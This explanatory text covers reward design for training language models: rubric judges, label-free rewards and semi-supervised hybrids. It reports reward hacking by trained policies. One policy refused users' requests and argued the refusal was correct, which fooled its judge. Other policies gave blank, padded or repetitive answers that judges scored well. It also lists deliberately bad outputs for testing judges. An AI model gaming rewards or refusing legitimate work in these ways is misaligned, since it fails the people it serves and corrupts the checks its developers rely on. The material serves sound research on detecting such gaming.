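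Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models graded answers to 300 test questions in each field using the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on training. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check, and measured the share that all three panel members rejected.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Before training, the same judge had agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, but that agreement was measured on ordinary answers, whereas the newly credited criteria reflect changes in the answers due to training. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria in both fields, and its share of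 rejected credits stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The two judges made similar mistakes. In about a third of the cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the necessary claim.

The second problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found was in the rubrics, and better judging did not solve it. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

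The rubrics help explain the difference. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Rubric authors can list the facts a good answer should mention much more easily than all the false or irrelevant things it might add. As training continued, answers grew longer and contained more incorrect claims. This evidence is correlational, with one run per setting. The panel consists of models, though they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. An obvious fix is to add criteria that penalize padding and false claims, but Mahmoud and colleagues have not yet tested it.

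Training can also defeat the trusted judge that researchers use to detect gaming. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold reward and trained smaller judges to imitate it. One small judge that compared pairs of answers agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of held-out pairs, yet the policy trained against it showed severe reward hacking. In another setting, adding rubrics raised a judge's agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect, but the policies still gamed it.

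Small judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to do better, because policies trained against them earned high rewards from the gold judge. The researchers then read 100 outputs from one of these policies and found that it consistently refused the user's request and argued that the refusal was correct. The gold judge still scored these outputs highly after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The outputs also won about 90% of comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public creative-writing benchmark judged by a different model, GPT-4.1. People should therefore read some of the highest-scoring outputs themselves, even if a stronger judge has approved them.

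### A test to run before training

Held-out accuracy can miss a rare exploit, as the correlation between proxy and true reward did in the earlier calculation. Suppose the invented company draws 100 outputs for each of 100 questions, and its reward gives each of the 10,000 outputs a score and a label of good or bad. An exploit appears in 160 outputs, scattered at random. All 160 are bad, but the reward labels them good and scores them above all the others.

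| Outputs | Number | Correctly labelled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 160 | 0 | 0% |
| All others | 9,840 | 9,000 | 91.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| Highest-scoring output for each question | 100 | about 20 at most | about 20% at most |

The chance that a given question has at least one exploit among its 100 outputs is 1 − 0.984¹⁰⁰, or about 80%. So the reward, though 90% accurate overall, is wrong on about 80 of its 100 top choices. Correcting all 840 of its other errors would raise accuracy to 98.4% but leave those 80 wrong choices in place, while correcting only the exploit would remove all 80 and raise accuracy to just 91.6%.

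The company can find this out with 200 of its 600 judgements. For each of 100 questions, staff rate the highest-scoring of 100 outputs (the winner) and one output drawn at random, without knowing which is which. The random outputs provide the usual estimate of accuracy and a baseline for the winners. If 60 of the random outputs are good but only 45 of the winners are, selecting outputs by this reward makes the assistant worse. With samples of this size, a difference of less than about 14 points could be due to chance. Even if all 100 winners are good, as many as 3% of winners across all questions could still be bad.

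To cover exploits that the policy does not yet produce, the company should also write some bad outputs by hand and score them:

- an empty answer, and one with only a stock opening phrase
- one sentence repeated many times
- a good answer padded to several times its length
- a good answer to a different question

These outputs need no human judgements, because their faults are known in advance. The padded answer should score no higher than the original, and the others should score below nearly every real answer. Judges often fail such checks. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that some judges accepted near-empty answers up to 80% of the time, and that training a judge on cut-off answers marked as wrong made it much more robust. Several versions of each bad output are worth trying, because Lyu and colleagues found that the rate at which a judge accepted one wording could differ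 by up to 67 percentage points from its average for that type of output.

The company should also count ties, because the policy learns nothing from a question when all its attempts tie. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses ties as one of its measures for assessing judges.

If several bad outputs pass, the developer has to decide which to fix first. Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the starting policy produces an exploit by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 outputs per training step, an exploit that appears in 2% of outputs and passes 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 0.3% of outputs and passes 90% of the time earns about 0.7. The first is more urgent, even though the judge accepts a larger share of the second.

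They tested this measure in 36 training runs with seven judges and 14 known exploits, and gaming took hold in 12 of the runs. The exploit with the highest product was the first to take hold in all 12. Ranking exploits by the judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right one in only 6. A judge's general accuracy was also a poor predictor of gaming. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was gamed in all three of its runs on hard questions, and the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. Gaming occurred only on hard questions, where an accepted exploit is often the only output in its group to earn a reward, so the test should include questions the assistant usually gets wrong.

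The policy in these runs was small and almost never produced the exploits by itself, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in its earlier training data, where they made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs. In six further runs they planted only two exploits, in less than 4% of the examples, and the product again identified the first to take hold every time. But it does not predict what comes next. When they blocked the exploit that had taken hold first in an earlier run and repeated the training, a different one took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had. A developer who fixes one fault should therefore run the whole test again before training.

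## Using the model's own agreement or confidence as the reward

A developer without a suitable reward model, AI judge or program can compute a label-free reward from the policy's own outputs by measuring how well its answers agree with each other or how confidently it produced them.

### Five rewards that need no labels

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rewards. (This is not the team that tested pseudo-labels for reward models.) In the formulas below, an output y consists of T *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. π_t is the policy's probability distribution over the token at position t, and y_t is the token it produced there. U is the distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. H is entropy, which is zero when the policy gives one token all the probability and grows as the policy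 spreads probability more evenly.

| Reward | Formula | Highest when |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if y ends in the most frequent answer among N samples, otherwise 0 | The samples agree |
| Self-certainty | Average over t of KL(U ‖ π_t) | Each distribution is far from even |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) × Σ H(π_t) | The policy is sure of each next token |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/T) × Σ ln π_t(y_t) | The tokens produced were likely ones, on average |
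| Probability | Product of all π_t(y_t) | The whole output was likely |

Zuo and colleagues introduced majority-vote training in 2025 under the name *test-time reinforcement learning*. It works well when wrong answers differ from each other. If a policy gets a sum right 40% of the time and its other attempts are spread over dozens of wrong numbers, the right answer wins nearly every large vote, and rewarding it makes it more common. The other four rewards depend on confident outputs being right more often than less confident ones.

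A vote also needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out most advice and summaries.

### Why training strengthens the first favourite

He and colleagues worked out what majority-vote training does to a single question. In each round, the current policy π_k answers the question N times and the vote fixes the reward r. The policy then moves towards whichever policy π maximises

average r − β × KL(π ‖ π_k)

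This is the RLHF objective, with the policy at the start of the round as the reference. Written out, it is the average over π's outputs of r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_k(y)). Now define a policy π* by

π*(y) = π_k(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*.

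With a reward of 1 or 0, π* multiplies the probability of every output that ends in the majority answer by e^(1/β), and then rescales all the probabilities. If the majority answer had a total probability of p before the round, its new probability is

p' = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The formula contains no term for whether the majority answer is right. In this invented case β is 1, a wrong answer starts at 40% and the right one at 35%, and each round reaches its optimum:

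| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but most frequent | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Right | 35% | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| All others | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% |

If the right answer had started at 40% instead, the same arithmetic would have taken it to 93%.

The convergence theorem of He and colleagues extends this to any number of rounds. It assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. The probability of the majority answer then converges to 1. The remaining probability shrinks geometrically, by a factor that approaches e^(−1/β) per round if every update reaches its optimum, and more slowly if updates are partial. The proof in the appendix uses the second assumption in this form, but the main text requires only that the majority answer's probability rise at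 every step. That is too weak, because a probability can rise forever and still level off at 60%.

In the limit, the policy produces only outputs that end in the majority answer, and the proportions among those outputs stay the same as before training. If a sound derivation and a lucky guess both reach the majority answer, training on the vote makes both more common by the same factor.

The first assumption is doubtful for close votes. In the example above, a vote among eight samples picks the right answer about 44% of the time, provided the other answers are too scattered to win. With 1,024 samples, this falls to about 3%. He and colleagues checked the theorem with 1,024 samples on four maths problems, and the majority answer never changed. On one problem, that answer's probability rose from 12.7% to 99.8% in 50 steps. Their ordinary training runs used eight samples, so the theorem describes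 questions with a clear favourite better than close ones.

The theorem also covers only the majority-vote reward. He and colleagues sketch a proof for most of the other rewards under further conditions, and say that self-certainty needs a separate analysis.

### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 maths problems. On three sets of competition problems, majority-vote training at first matched or beat training on the true answers. Later the model overoptimised the majority-vote reward, which kept rising while accuracy fell.

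They then varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples across the five rewards. Performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Even a run that combined the most stable choices collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems.

The rewards failed in different ways. Majority vote and self-certainty declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass. The probability reward led to very short answers because it multiplies token probabilities, so a policy can raise it greatly by leaving out its reasoning. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, while a hundred such tokens have a product of about 0.00003.

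Both entropy rewards average over tokens, which removes the advantage of short outputs but lets a policy raise its reward by repeating itself. Once a policy starts repeating a phrase, it soon assigns each next token a probability close to 1. For example, a hundred tokens of reasoning at a probability of 0.9 each score −0.105 on trajectory-level entropy, and adding 900 repeated tokens at 0.999 each raises the score to −0.011. The policies trained on these rewards did fill their outputs with repetition.

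He et al. also trained the model on 25 maths problems one at a time, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. In 22 cases, the answer the model gave when it always chose the most likely token stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Training on one problem could still help with another. The researchers picked six problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong and trained the model on each separately. The model began to solve two other problems that it had been getting wrong. But these were the same two it had begun to solve when trained on them directly. It already tended to be most confident in its correct answers to them, so general sharpening was enough to bring those answers out.

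In runs of 600 steps each, majority-vote training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking on 512 or more. The results for 32, 128 and 512 held across three random seeds. In one extreme test, the initial majority answer was wrong on almost all of 32 problems. The model learned those wrong answers but still improved on two sets of competition problems. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. The policy trained on 32 problems had moved 0.057 nats from its starting point, about half as far as the one trained on 512.

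Rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence are recommended mainly for adapting the model to a small set of test questions. On 40 competition problems, training without labels improved accuracy and did not collapse.

They also propose using the collapse as a measurement. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse during majority-vote training tended to gain more from later training on true answers. They say this test needs no true answers. But they define collapse as the point where *reward accuracy*, which compares the vote's rewards with those that the true answers would give, falls below 1%. The test therefore requires true answers to at least a sample of the questions.

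### How wrong votes can still give useful updates

The theorem cannot explain all of the early gains. If training only strengthened the model's most common answer to each question, a wrong majority would never become right. Yet Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that the first majority-vote method raised the share of 500 maths problems with a correct majority from 66.4% to 85.2%. They argue that the earlier analysis was mistaken to treat each question separately, because training adds up the updates from a whole batch of questions and applies the sum to one shared set of parameters. In their measurements, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's outputs on that question, and the rest came from other questions in the batch.

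The effect of wrong votes therefore depends on whether their errors add up. In a hypothetical batch of 256 questions, each contributes one unit to the update in a shared useful direction. The vote is wrong on 64 of them, and each error adds five units at right angles to that direction. If the errors are unrelated, their total length grows with the square root of their number, which gives 5 × √64, or 40 units. The combined update then points about 9 degrees away from the useful direction. If all 64 errors point the same way, they add up to 320 units and the update is off by 51 degrees.

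Random errors in the reward shrink the expected update but don't change its direction. Suppose each reward r is either 1 or 0 and is flipped with probability ε. Its expected value is then ε + (1 − 2ε)r. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant ε, so the expected update is the correct one multiplied by 1 − 2ε. If 30% of rewards are flipped, the expected update is 40% of its original size.

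Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing the updates that different rewards would produce from the same set of Qwen3-1.7B-Base outputs. They corrupted the true rewards either at random or by length. The length rule flipped the rewards for the longest correct outputs and the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives the estimated cosine between the update from each corrupted reward and the update from the true reward. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

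| Share of rewards that are wrong | Random errors | Errors that follow length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The majority-vote reward was wrong on 7.5% of these outputs, and its cosine was 0.997. Across five models from the Qwen and Llama families, the majority-vote estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013. On 76 questions where the majority of Qwen3-4B-Base's answers was wrong, the batch update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

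The two kinds of training still had different results, even though training on votes pointed the right way at each step. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps on each reward and tested it on 500 maths problems. The accuracy of a single sample rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority votes and 26.2 with true answers. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose by 2.6 points with votes and 9.9 with true answers. Training on votes mostly made the model give its most common answer more consistently, while training on true answers did more to change which answer was most common.

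The errors also began to add up over time. The vote's errors at different training steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the correct updates. The shared part of the errors is small, but Wilson and colleagues could detect it within nine steps. They did not study long runs, and the most stable run by He and colleagues lasted about fifty times as long as theirs.

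### How a shared bias grows

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) found that prolonged majority-vote training can end with the model giving the same answer to every problem. A theory that treats each question separately can't explain this, because it predicts that the model's most common answer to each question will stay the same. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation that also accounts for the effect of the number of problems.

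The model has N questions, each with two possible answers, "+" and "−". For question i, the log-odds of answering "+" are

z_i = u_i + λv

where u_i belongs to that question alone and v is a bias that all the questions share, such as a liking for a certain number or format. The coupling λ measures how strongly the shared bias affects each answer. With three samples per vote, the average push on a question's log-odds is

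F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of "+". The push is zero at 50%, where votes are equally likely to go either way, and again at 0% and 100%, where nothing is left to change. With learning rate η, each question then changes at the rate

(η/N) × F(z_i) + ηλ² × (average F over all questions)

The first term is each question's own sharpening, and the second is the effect of the shared bias.

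Suppose the answer is "+" 62% of the time on half the questions and 38% of the time on the other half. The pushes are +0.058 and −0.058, so the shared bias doesn't move. If sampling noise then raises every question's log-odds by 0.1, the pushes become +0.067 and −0.047. Their average is now positive, so the shared bias grows and the imbalance gets worse. In this model, the feedback amplifies a common push when p, the probability of answering "+", is between about 21% and 79%. Outside that range, it counteracts the push.

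The outcome depends on which process is faster. Each question's own parameters receive only 1/N of the training, so with more questions, each takes longer to settle. The shared bias receives a contribution from every question and grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. A larger training set therefore gives it more time to grow before the questions settle. Ding derives a critical number of questions,

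N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(F_max / F_start))

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, F_max is the largest possible push, about 0.096, and F_start is the push at the starting confidence. In Ding's simulations a value of about 2.6 in place of ln(1/δ) fits well. With λ = 0.1 and the starting probabilities above, the formula gives about 510 questions, and the simulated threshold was 536. Doubling λ would cut it to roughly a quarter. In simulated runs that collapsed, the majority-vote reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

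Ding also trained a small neural network to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. An ordinary network collapsed more often as the training set grew. A version in which no shared bias could affect the answers never collapsed, and adding a shared bias back restored the collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. The numerical predictions were less successful. Simulations based on measurements taken before reward training matched the outcome in 71% of cases, no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse. One network that should have been safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test any pretrained language models.

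A bonus for keeping "+" and "−" equally common prevented the collapse to one answer. It also preserved accuracy in the simple model, but in the neural network the balanced answers came to follow a pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy fell to chance.

According to both October 2026 papers, the danger comes from errors that many questions share, and the number of wrong votes alone does not determine the risk. Wilson and colleagues show that the errors nearly cancel over a few training steps, while Ding shows how a small shared remainder could grow over many. This fits the early gains and later collapse that He and colleagues observed, though nobody has yet measured the growth of a shared bias in a language model from the first step to the collapse.

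Wilson and colleagues recommend training on fresh and varied questions, because errors may accumulate when the same ones are repeated. But in He and colleagues' experiments, a run that repeated 32 problems 600 times each stayed stable, while a run that repeated 512 problems fewer than 40 times each did not. Ding's theory explains this result, since the model quickly settles on answers to a small set of questions, even if some of those answers are wrong. The evidence so far favours the small set for long runs without labels.

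### Which models and subjects benefit

Many of the positive results for these rewards come from Qwen models on mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen models with Meta's Llama models on maths, science and graph puzzles, using 1,024 training questions. Majority voting gave lasting improvement only to Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining, and only on maths and science. A general Qwen model improved on science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Earlier, He and colleagues had found self-certainty to be one of the slowest rewards to fail, but they tuned each reward separately and compared them within a single pass through the data.

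These experiments also used labels to select questions. Rahman and colleagues kept only questions that a given model answered correctly between 1 and 15 times out of 16, which required knowing the true answers. A developer without those answers can't remove questions the model never gets right this way, and a vote on those questions can only reward a wrong answer.

*Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for general Qwen models. The researchers trained three models for two passes through about 14,000 maths problems and averaged their accuracy over eight tests, six of them mathematical.

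| Model | Before training | Token-level entropy | Majority vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 27.3% | 29.2% | 27.8% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 40.0% | 44.0% | 46.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 44.9% | 47.1% | 50.2% | 53.5% |

Using the majority vote as the reward produced 82% of the gain from using true answers on the smaller Qwen model, 62% on the larger one and only 12% on Llama. The training was too short to rule out a later collapse.

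Du and colleagues also tried to make the vote itself more reliable. Their method makes a temporary copy of the policy, trains it for one step to avoid its most confident tokens, and samples again. It then picks the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its shares in the two sets of samples. For example, if a wrong answer falls from 40% to 15% after this step and the right one falls from 35% to 30%, their harmonic means are 0.22 and 0.32, so the method picks the right answer. Average accuracy rose to 31.4% on Llama, and to 47.4% and 50.9% on the Qwen models. The method helps when the most common answer is wrong and loses more of its share than the right answer does, but it can't identify an error that stays common after the step.

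The Llama results also limit what one can conclude from the direction of updates. Wilson and colleagues found that majority votes and true answers gave Llama 3.2 updates in the same expected direction before training, but majority voting failed on that model in Rahman and colleagues' experiments. The two teams used different questions, but a plausible reason for the failure is that Llama had less of a common direction to learn from. Even two updates based on true answers, from separate halves of the questions, agreed less for Llama (a cosine of 0.37) than for any Qwen model (at least 0.6).

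Rahman and colleagues traced much of the difference to earlier training. They trained a base Llama model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text, then on written-out reasoning for 43,500 problems. Majority voting then improved the model substantially. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions did not have this effect. However, the researchers had selected reasoning that reached correct answers, so this preparation relied on far more verified answers than a developer with a few hundred labels has.

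### Checking for shared errors with a few labels

In the invented company, voting could work for questions with short answers, such as the amount of a refund or the number of days allowed for a return. The company can write reference answers for a random sample of 100 of these questions and check how often the assistant's majority answer is right.

Suppose the vote is right on 85 of 100 questions. The 15 errors might be unrelated slips, such as a misread order date or a wrong delivery charge. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that a short training run could tolerate these. But suppose the company recently cut its return period from 30 days to 14, and 12 of the 15 errors give the old period. Accuracy is still 85%, but those 12 votes all push the assistant towards the same false statement. The company should then leave questions about returns out of the voting, or use labelled examples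 to correct the answers. A program that looks up the current return period would be safer than either, because its result doesn't depend on the assistant's own answers.

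## Tying unlabelled data to labelled data and choosing what to label next

Reference answers can be used to check a vote before training and to supply part of the reward during training. Semi-supervised RLVR uses a *hybrid reward*, which scores responses to labelled questions against the true answers and responses to the rest with an automatic reward, such as the majority vote.

### Why mixing the two rewards is not enough

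*TraPO* tested this with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled maths problems. The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Reward for the 3,000 unlabelled problems | Maths | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (training on the 1,000 labelled problems only) | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Majority vote | 39.2% | 50.2% |
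| Self-certainty | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| Token-level entropy | 40.0% | 49.7% |
| The selection method described below | 42.6% | 56.1% |
| True answers | 43.1% | 56.7% |

Adding 3,000 problems with an entropy reward raised maths scores by 0.6 points and lowered scores on other subjects by 2.4. Adding the same problems with true answers raised maths scores by 3.7 points, so the problems were worth training on.

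A hybrid reward scores labelled questions against their true answers and unlabelled questions by vote, but it does not by itself correct wrong votes. Training on a labelled question corrects a wrong vote on another question only if the policy gets both wrong for the same reason and the training removes that reason. Otherwise, the wrong votes continue to reward wrong answers, even as the labelled questions train the policy towards right ones.

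### Selecting unlabelled questions by their history

The method in *TraPO* uses the labelled questions to decide which votes to train on. It compares how the policy's answers to each question change during training, in five steps:

1. In each pass through the data, the policy answers every question several times. For a labelled question, the *pass rate* is the share of attempts that match the true answer. For an unlabelled question, it is the share that match the majority answer in that pass.
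2. Each question's pass rates form a list, its history, which grows by one number per pass.
3. During a warm-up, only the labelled questions change the policy. The unlabelled questions just accumulate histories.
4. After the warm-up, the method averages the histories of the labelled questions and computes the cosine similarity between this average and each unlabelled history. A cosine of 1 means that the two lists are proportional.
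5. An unlabelled question enters training if its similarity is among the highest or exceeds a fixed threshold. A mask sets the contribution of every other unlabelled question to zero. The selected histories then join the labelled ones in the reference average.

The idea behind the method is that a policy that is really learning to solve an unlabelled question should improve on it the same way it does on questions with known answers. The method worked best with about the top 30% of unlabelled questions. Including more added more wrong votes, and short warm-ups made the votes unstable.

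Training on 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems gave 42.6% accuracy on maths, compared with 38.3% for the best label-free method, which was trained on 45,000 problems. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the selection rule, because training on the 1,000 labelled problems alone already gave 39.4%. The gain over that baseline is a better measure, and selection achieved 3.2 of the 3.7 points that labelling the other 3,000 problems would have added.

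A larger run with 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems averaged 45.6% on maths, compared with 45.5% for training on 45,000 true answers. According to the abstract, there was an improvement on every test, but in the results table the larger run is behind on two of the maths tests.

Selection also helped when the unlabelled questions came from other subjects. With 1,000 labelled maths problems and 1,000 unlabelled non-maths questions, the method averaged 41.0% on maths and 56.9% on the other subjects, compared with 35.2% and 45.8% for ordinary mixing with majority votes. On a Llama model, label-free training collapsed within tens of steps, while the selective method kept improving.

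### What a history leaves out

A rising pass rate on a labelled question means that the policy is right more often, while on an unlabelled question it means only that the policy's answers agree with each other more often. If a wrong answer becomes more common at the same pace as right answers do on other questions, its pass-rate history will look the same as theirs.

Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the pass rates. Suppose the average labelled history over four passes is 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6. The majority answers to these invented unlabelled questions are all wrong:

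| History of the wrong answer | Similarity to the labelled average |
|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 (gains at the same pace) | 1.00 |
| 0.15, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 (half as common throughout) | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (unanimous from the start) | 0.97 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 (becomes less common) | 0.88 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 (erratic) | 0.73 |

Selection of this kind can remove erratic votes, but it easily lets through consistent errors. Once selected, an error becomes part of the average that the method compares other questions against. A history can also hide a change in the majority answer, because each pass rate refers to the majority answer in its own pass. A question can have a smoothly rising history even if its most common answer switches from 12 to 15.

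In practice, similarity tracked correctness on maths problems. The policy's accuracy on the 10% of unlabelled questions with the highest similarity was over 40% better than on the lowest 10%. But wrong answers to maths problems tend to be scattered and therefore unstable, whereas an assistant that has learned an outdated return period will give it consistently.

Yang and colleagues, whose team overlaps heavily with *TraPO*'s, include two refinements in their framework for RLVR with fewer labels. The first accepts an unlabelled question only if its current majority answer has a high pass rate, a rising trend and a stable history. This rule would reject the last four rows of the table, but not necessarily the first.

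The second, GeoMin, records the policy's internal activations on right and wrong attempts at labelled questions and finds the layers where the two groups differ most. On an unlabelled question, attempts that give the majority answer should resemble the right group, and the other attempts should resemble the wrong one. This might catch an answer the policy guessed, even if it guesses consistently. It seems less likely to catch a false fact that the policy retrieves the same way as a true one.

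Their framework can also down-weight doubtful questions instead of dropping them. It multiplies each attempt's relative score by a reliability weight w between 0 and 1, so a question with w = 0.5 moves the policy half as far as it would at w = 1. On a business task with 500 labels, Yang and colleagues report that reliability-aware training of this sort raised the normalised score by up to 14 points.

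### True answers beside an AI judge

An AI judge can fill the gaps in a hybrid reward too. In *distillation*, a large model helps to train a small one. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained small models on maths problems, with a larger model judging the attempts at unlabelled ones. The judge read the whole solution and had to answer whether it was correct with "Yes" or "No". In most of the experiments the reward was

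p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

where p is the probability that the judge gave to each word. Rewards below 0.35 became zero. A judge that gave "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.1 would therefore produce a reward of 0.89. This takes a single step of computation, which makes it cheap enough to score every attempt.

These results are for a student with 125 million parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The *reranker* is a separate model that predicts whether a solution is correct. It was trained on GSM8K solutions, so the rows that use it still depend on some labelled data.

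| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True answers, 7,356 problems | 30.5% |
| Judge, the same problems | 29.2% |
| Judge, 385,000 unlabelled problems | 33.1% |
| True answers and judge, labelled and unlabelled problems | 35.1% |
| Judge and reranker, unlabelled problems | 40.7% |
| All three, labelled and unlabelled problems | 40.1% |

On the same problems, the judge did slightly worse than true answers. Its overall advantage came only from being able to score fifty times as many problems. Adding true answers to the judge and reranker didn't raise accuracy.

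The true answers mainly made training more stable. Shen and colleagues trained a student with 350 million parameters on SVAMP, another set of word problems, and it collapsed when the reward came from the judge alone or the reranker alone. Neither run collapsed when they added true answers for about 3,000 SVAMP problems. The student scored 46.6% with all three rewards combined, compared with 41.4% with true answers alone.

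The student's task was to complete a short Python program, but in the collapsed runs it had learned to write almost nothing. When asked for the price of a 76-dollar pack of DVDs after a 25-dollar discount, it added no code to the heading and problem description it had been given, and still got a good score. Other outputs were just a number. The judge gave such outputs much higher rewards than a reasonable program with a mistake in it. Yet before training, the same judge had preferred the correct solution in 88% of 200 pairs made from the untrained student's attempts.

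The true answers did not always prevent this. Shen and colleagues mention that gaming sometimes continued on the unlabelled problems while rewards on the labelled ones looked normal. A simple calculation shows how that can happen. In this invented case, honest attempts are right 40% of the time and get an average score of 0.5 from the judge. Blank answers are never right but get 0.8. If labelled questions carry a share λ of the training weight, the average rewards are

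- honest attempts everywhere: 0.4λ + 0.5(1 − λ)
- blank answers everywhere: 0.8(1 − λ)

Honest attempts earn more than blank answers only if λ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. At λ = 0.5, honest attempts earn 0.45 and blank answers earn 0.40. But a policy that can tell the labelled questions from the unlabelled ones can average 0.60 by attempting the labelled ones and leaving the rest blank.

The labelled questions should resemble the unlabelled ones and carry enough weight. If 600 of the invented company's 20,000 questions had reference answers, each would have to count about 24 times as much as an unlabelled question for the labelled set to make up 43% of the total weight. The policy might then memorise the 600 answers. The right weight depends on how easily the policy can exploit the judge. On harder competition problems, Shen and colleagues got their best result with a tenth of the weight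 on true answers.

In one setting where gaming persisted, they also tried telling the student to show its reasoning and giving zero reward to programs shorter than four lines. This didn't work reliably, because some runs then got zero reward on everything and still collapsed. In runs without gaming, the same changes made performance worse.

### Choosing the next question to label

So far the labelled set has been fixed. A developer who can still buy labels during training has to choose which questions to label. The obvious choices are random questions or those on which the policy seems least certain.

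In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang and colleagues compared these choices for reference answers. Training stayed stable when they removed every question with a wrong vote, which confirmed that wrong votes were the main cause of collapse in their runs. They then asked which wrong votes do the most harm.

Their measure, the *corrective advantage gap*, starts from the relative scores that a group of attempts receives in RLVR. One list of scores comes from the vote and another from the true answer, and the gap is the distance between the two lists. If the vote is right, the gap is zero. If it is wrong, with m of G attempts in the majority and k attempts right (k at least 1), the distance works out to

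√(2G × (1 + √(mk / ((G − m)(G − k)))))

The table gives some cases with eight attempts. The last column is the cosine between the two updates in the simplest case, where the attempts pull the policy in unrelated directions with equal strength.

| Attempts with the wrong majority answer | Attempts with the right answer | Other attempts | Gap | Cosine between updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 5.66 | −1.00 |
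| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5.33 | −0.77 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4.41 | −0.22 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 2.83 | no correct update |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no update from either |

In the first row, a label reverses the update. In the fourth, every attempt is wrong, so the true answer gives them all a reward of zero. The label stops a harmful update but leaves no correct attempt to reinforce. Uncertainty is a poor guide to which questions to label partly because questions with widely scattered answers are often ones the policy can't yet solve.

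The last row has a gap of zero because a unanimous vote produces no update, whether it is right or wrong. A gap of zero makes sense if the aim is to protect the current training step. But for a company that wants true answers, a unanimous error may be the most important kind to find, and neither this measure nor an uncertainty measure would select it.

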